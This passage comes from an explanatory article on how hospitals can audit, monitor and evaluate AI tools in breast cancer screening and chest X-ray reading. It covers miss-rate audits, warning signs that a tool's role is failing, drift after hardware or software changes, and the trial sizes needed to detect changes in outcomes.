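| Common condition, as in London's retinal screening | 125 | 78% | 0.6% |
| Breast cancer at screening | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| Very rare condition | 1 | 90% | 90% |

The AI in the last row could miss almost every patient with the disease and still pass the audit. In the German PRAIM study of breast screening, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 of the women whom the software tagged as normal. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 such women would find no cancers about 60% of the time. To show that the AI in the second row misses no more than 2% of cancers, a programme would need to audit 15,000 cases and find no missed cancers.

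These figures hold only if the auditors notice every miss. If they notice only 80%, the limit after a clean audit of 3,000 rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. Registries can reveal misses that the auditors overlook, but often only years later.

A hospital can find more misses with the same effort by re-reading suspicious cases instead of a random sample. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports and found possible discrepancies in 5,289. An outside radiologist reviewed these in less than five hours and identified 47 relevant findings missing from the reports. A hospital could use a second AI in the same way to check the cases that the first one cleared. Such an audit finds individual patients who need help, but the hospital would still need a random sample to estimate the overall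 miss rate, because both AIs may miss the same cases.

### Signs that a role is failing

The right response to a warning sign depends on its cause.

| Sign | Move the threshold if | Change the role if | Withdraw the tool if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff override more flags | Most of the overridden flags are false | The flags are right but come at a bad time or reach the wrong person | No threshold gives acceptable numbers of misses and false flags |
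| Agreement approaches 100% | The AI flags only cases that staff would find anyway | Staff accept wrong answers too, so they should record a decision first | The AI still adds nothing when staff decide first |
| Work moves to arbitration | Arbitrators reject most of the AI's flags | Total staff time is no lower than before, so the AI should sort cases and not vote on them | Delays put patients at risk and neither change helps |
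| The base rate shifts | The current role still has the lowest expected cost | Another role now has a lower cost | Working without AI now has the lowest cost |

A hospital should also suspend the tool at once if misses exceed the agreed limit, or if its results change sharply and nobody can explain why.

High agreement between a radiologist and an AI can be hard to interpret when the condition is rare. If each flags 4% of cases, they agree on 92% of all cases even if they never flag the same one. Agreement is more informative when measured only on cases that at least one of them flagged. Hiding the AI's answer in a random sample of cases also shows what people decide alone. Connie Lehman, a radiologist at Harvard Medical School, raised a related concern in an interview with AuntMinnie, asking whether triage would be safe if radiologists eventually said, "I barely look at the low-risk cases".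 Reading times for low-scoring cases would show whether this is happening.

Arbitrations should be counted separately. In the study by Warren and colleagues, they rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. Even if an arbitration took five times as long as a single reading, the first centre would still have saved 36% of its reading time and the second 44%.

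When the number of flags rises, the hospital should check whether confirmed cases have risen too. A rise in both may mean that the base rate has shifted, while a rise in flags alone may mean that the images or the software have changed. In older data that Kelly and colleagues examined, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the previous model. A new machine is therefore a reason to repeat the silent trial.

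A software update is also a reason to check the tool again, even if the update improves it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of an AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. A programme that sends top-scoring cases to two readers would have to check how many healthy women now also get that score.

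A change in how often the AI flags patients can show up much sooner than a change in how many cancers are found. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and the AI normally flags 6.7% of them. With only chance variation, the weekly rate would usually fall between about 4.5% and 9%, so a doubling would stand out within a week. But if screening finds cancer in about 8 women per 1,000, the service finds only four cancers a week, and it would need almost a year of data to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in that rate. Recall and override rates are therefore useful early warnings, but they cannot show whether the AI is still finding the right patients.

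### Checking outcomes

Better accuracy does not guarantee better health. AI Consult improved clinicians' records in Kenya but was not shown to improve patients' outcomes, and the extra cancers found by a screening programme can include some that would never have caused harm. A hospital should also track the outcome it wants to improve, such as deaths or interval cancers. These outcomes are often rare, so trials that measure them have to be very large.

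For a trial with two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a good approximation is:

People needed per group = 16 × average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, rates from MASAI | 5.0 per 1,000 | 6.4 per 1,000 | About 46,000 |
| Interval cancers, rates from MASAI | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 | About 600,000 |
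| Hospital deaths, invented rates | 30 per 1,000 | 27 per 1,000 | About 49,000 |

With about 53,000 women in each group, the MASAI trial showed that AI-supported screening found more cancers, but a trial would need more than ten times as many women to confirm a fall in interval cancers of the size MASAI measured. Halving the expected benefit roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Randomising clinic days or doctors instead of individual patients usually raises that number further.

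Even showing that a tool is not much worse takes a large trial. Gommers and colleagues only narrowly ruled out a 20% rise in interval cancers. If both groups had had the same rate, a confidence interval of similar width would have included rises of up to about 34%, so the trial could not have ruled out a 20% rise.

Few hospitals can run a trial of this size alone, but many could pool their results if they used the AI in the same role and measured the same outcome. Pooled results are not useful if the role differs between hospitals. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined three trials designed to answer different questions, and the pooled result was compatible with anything from 17% fewer cancers found to 55% more. The review advises against using this result.
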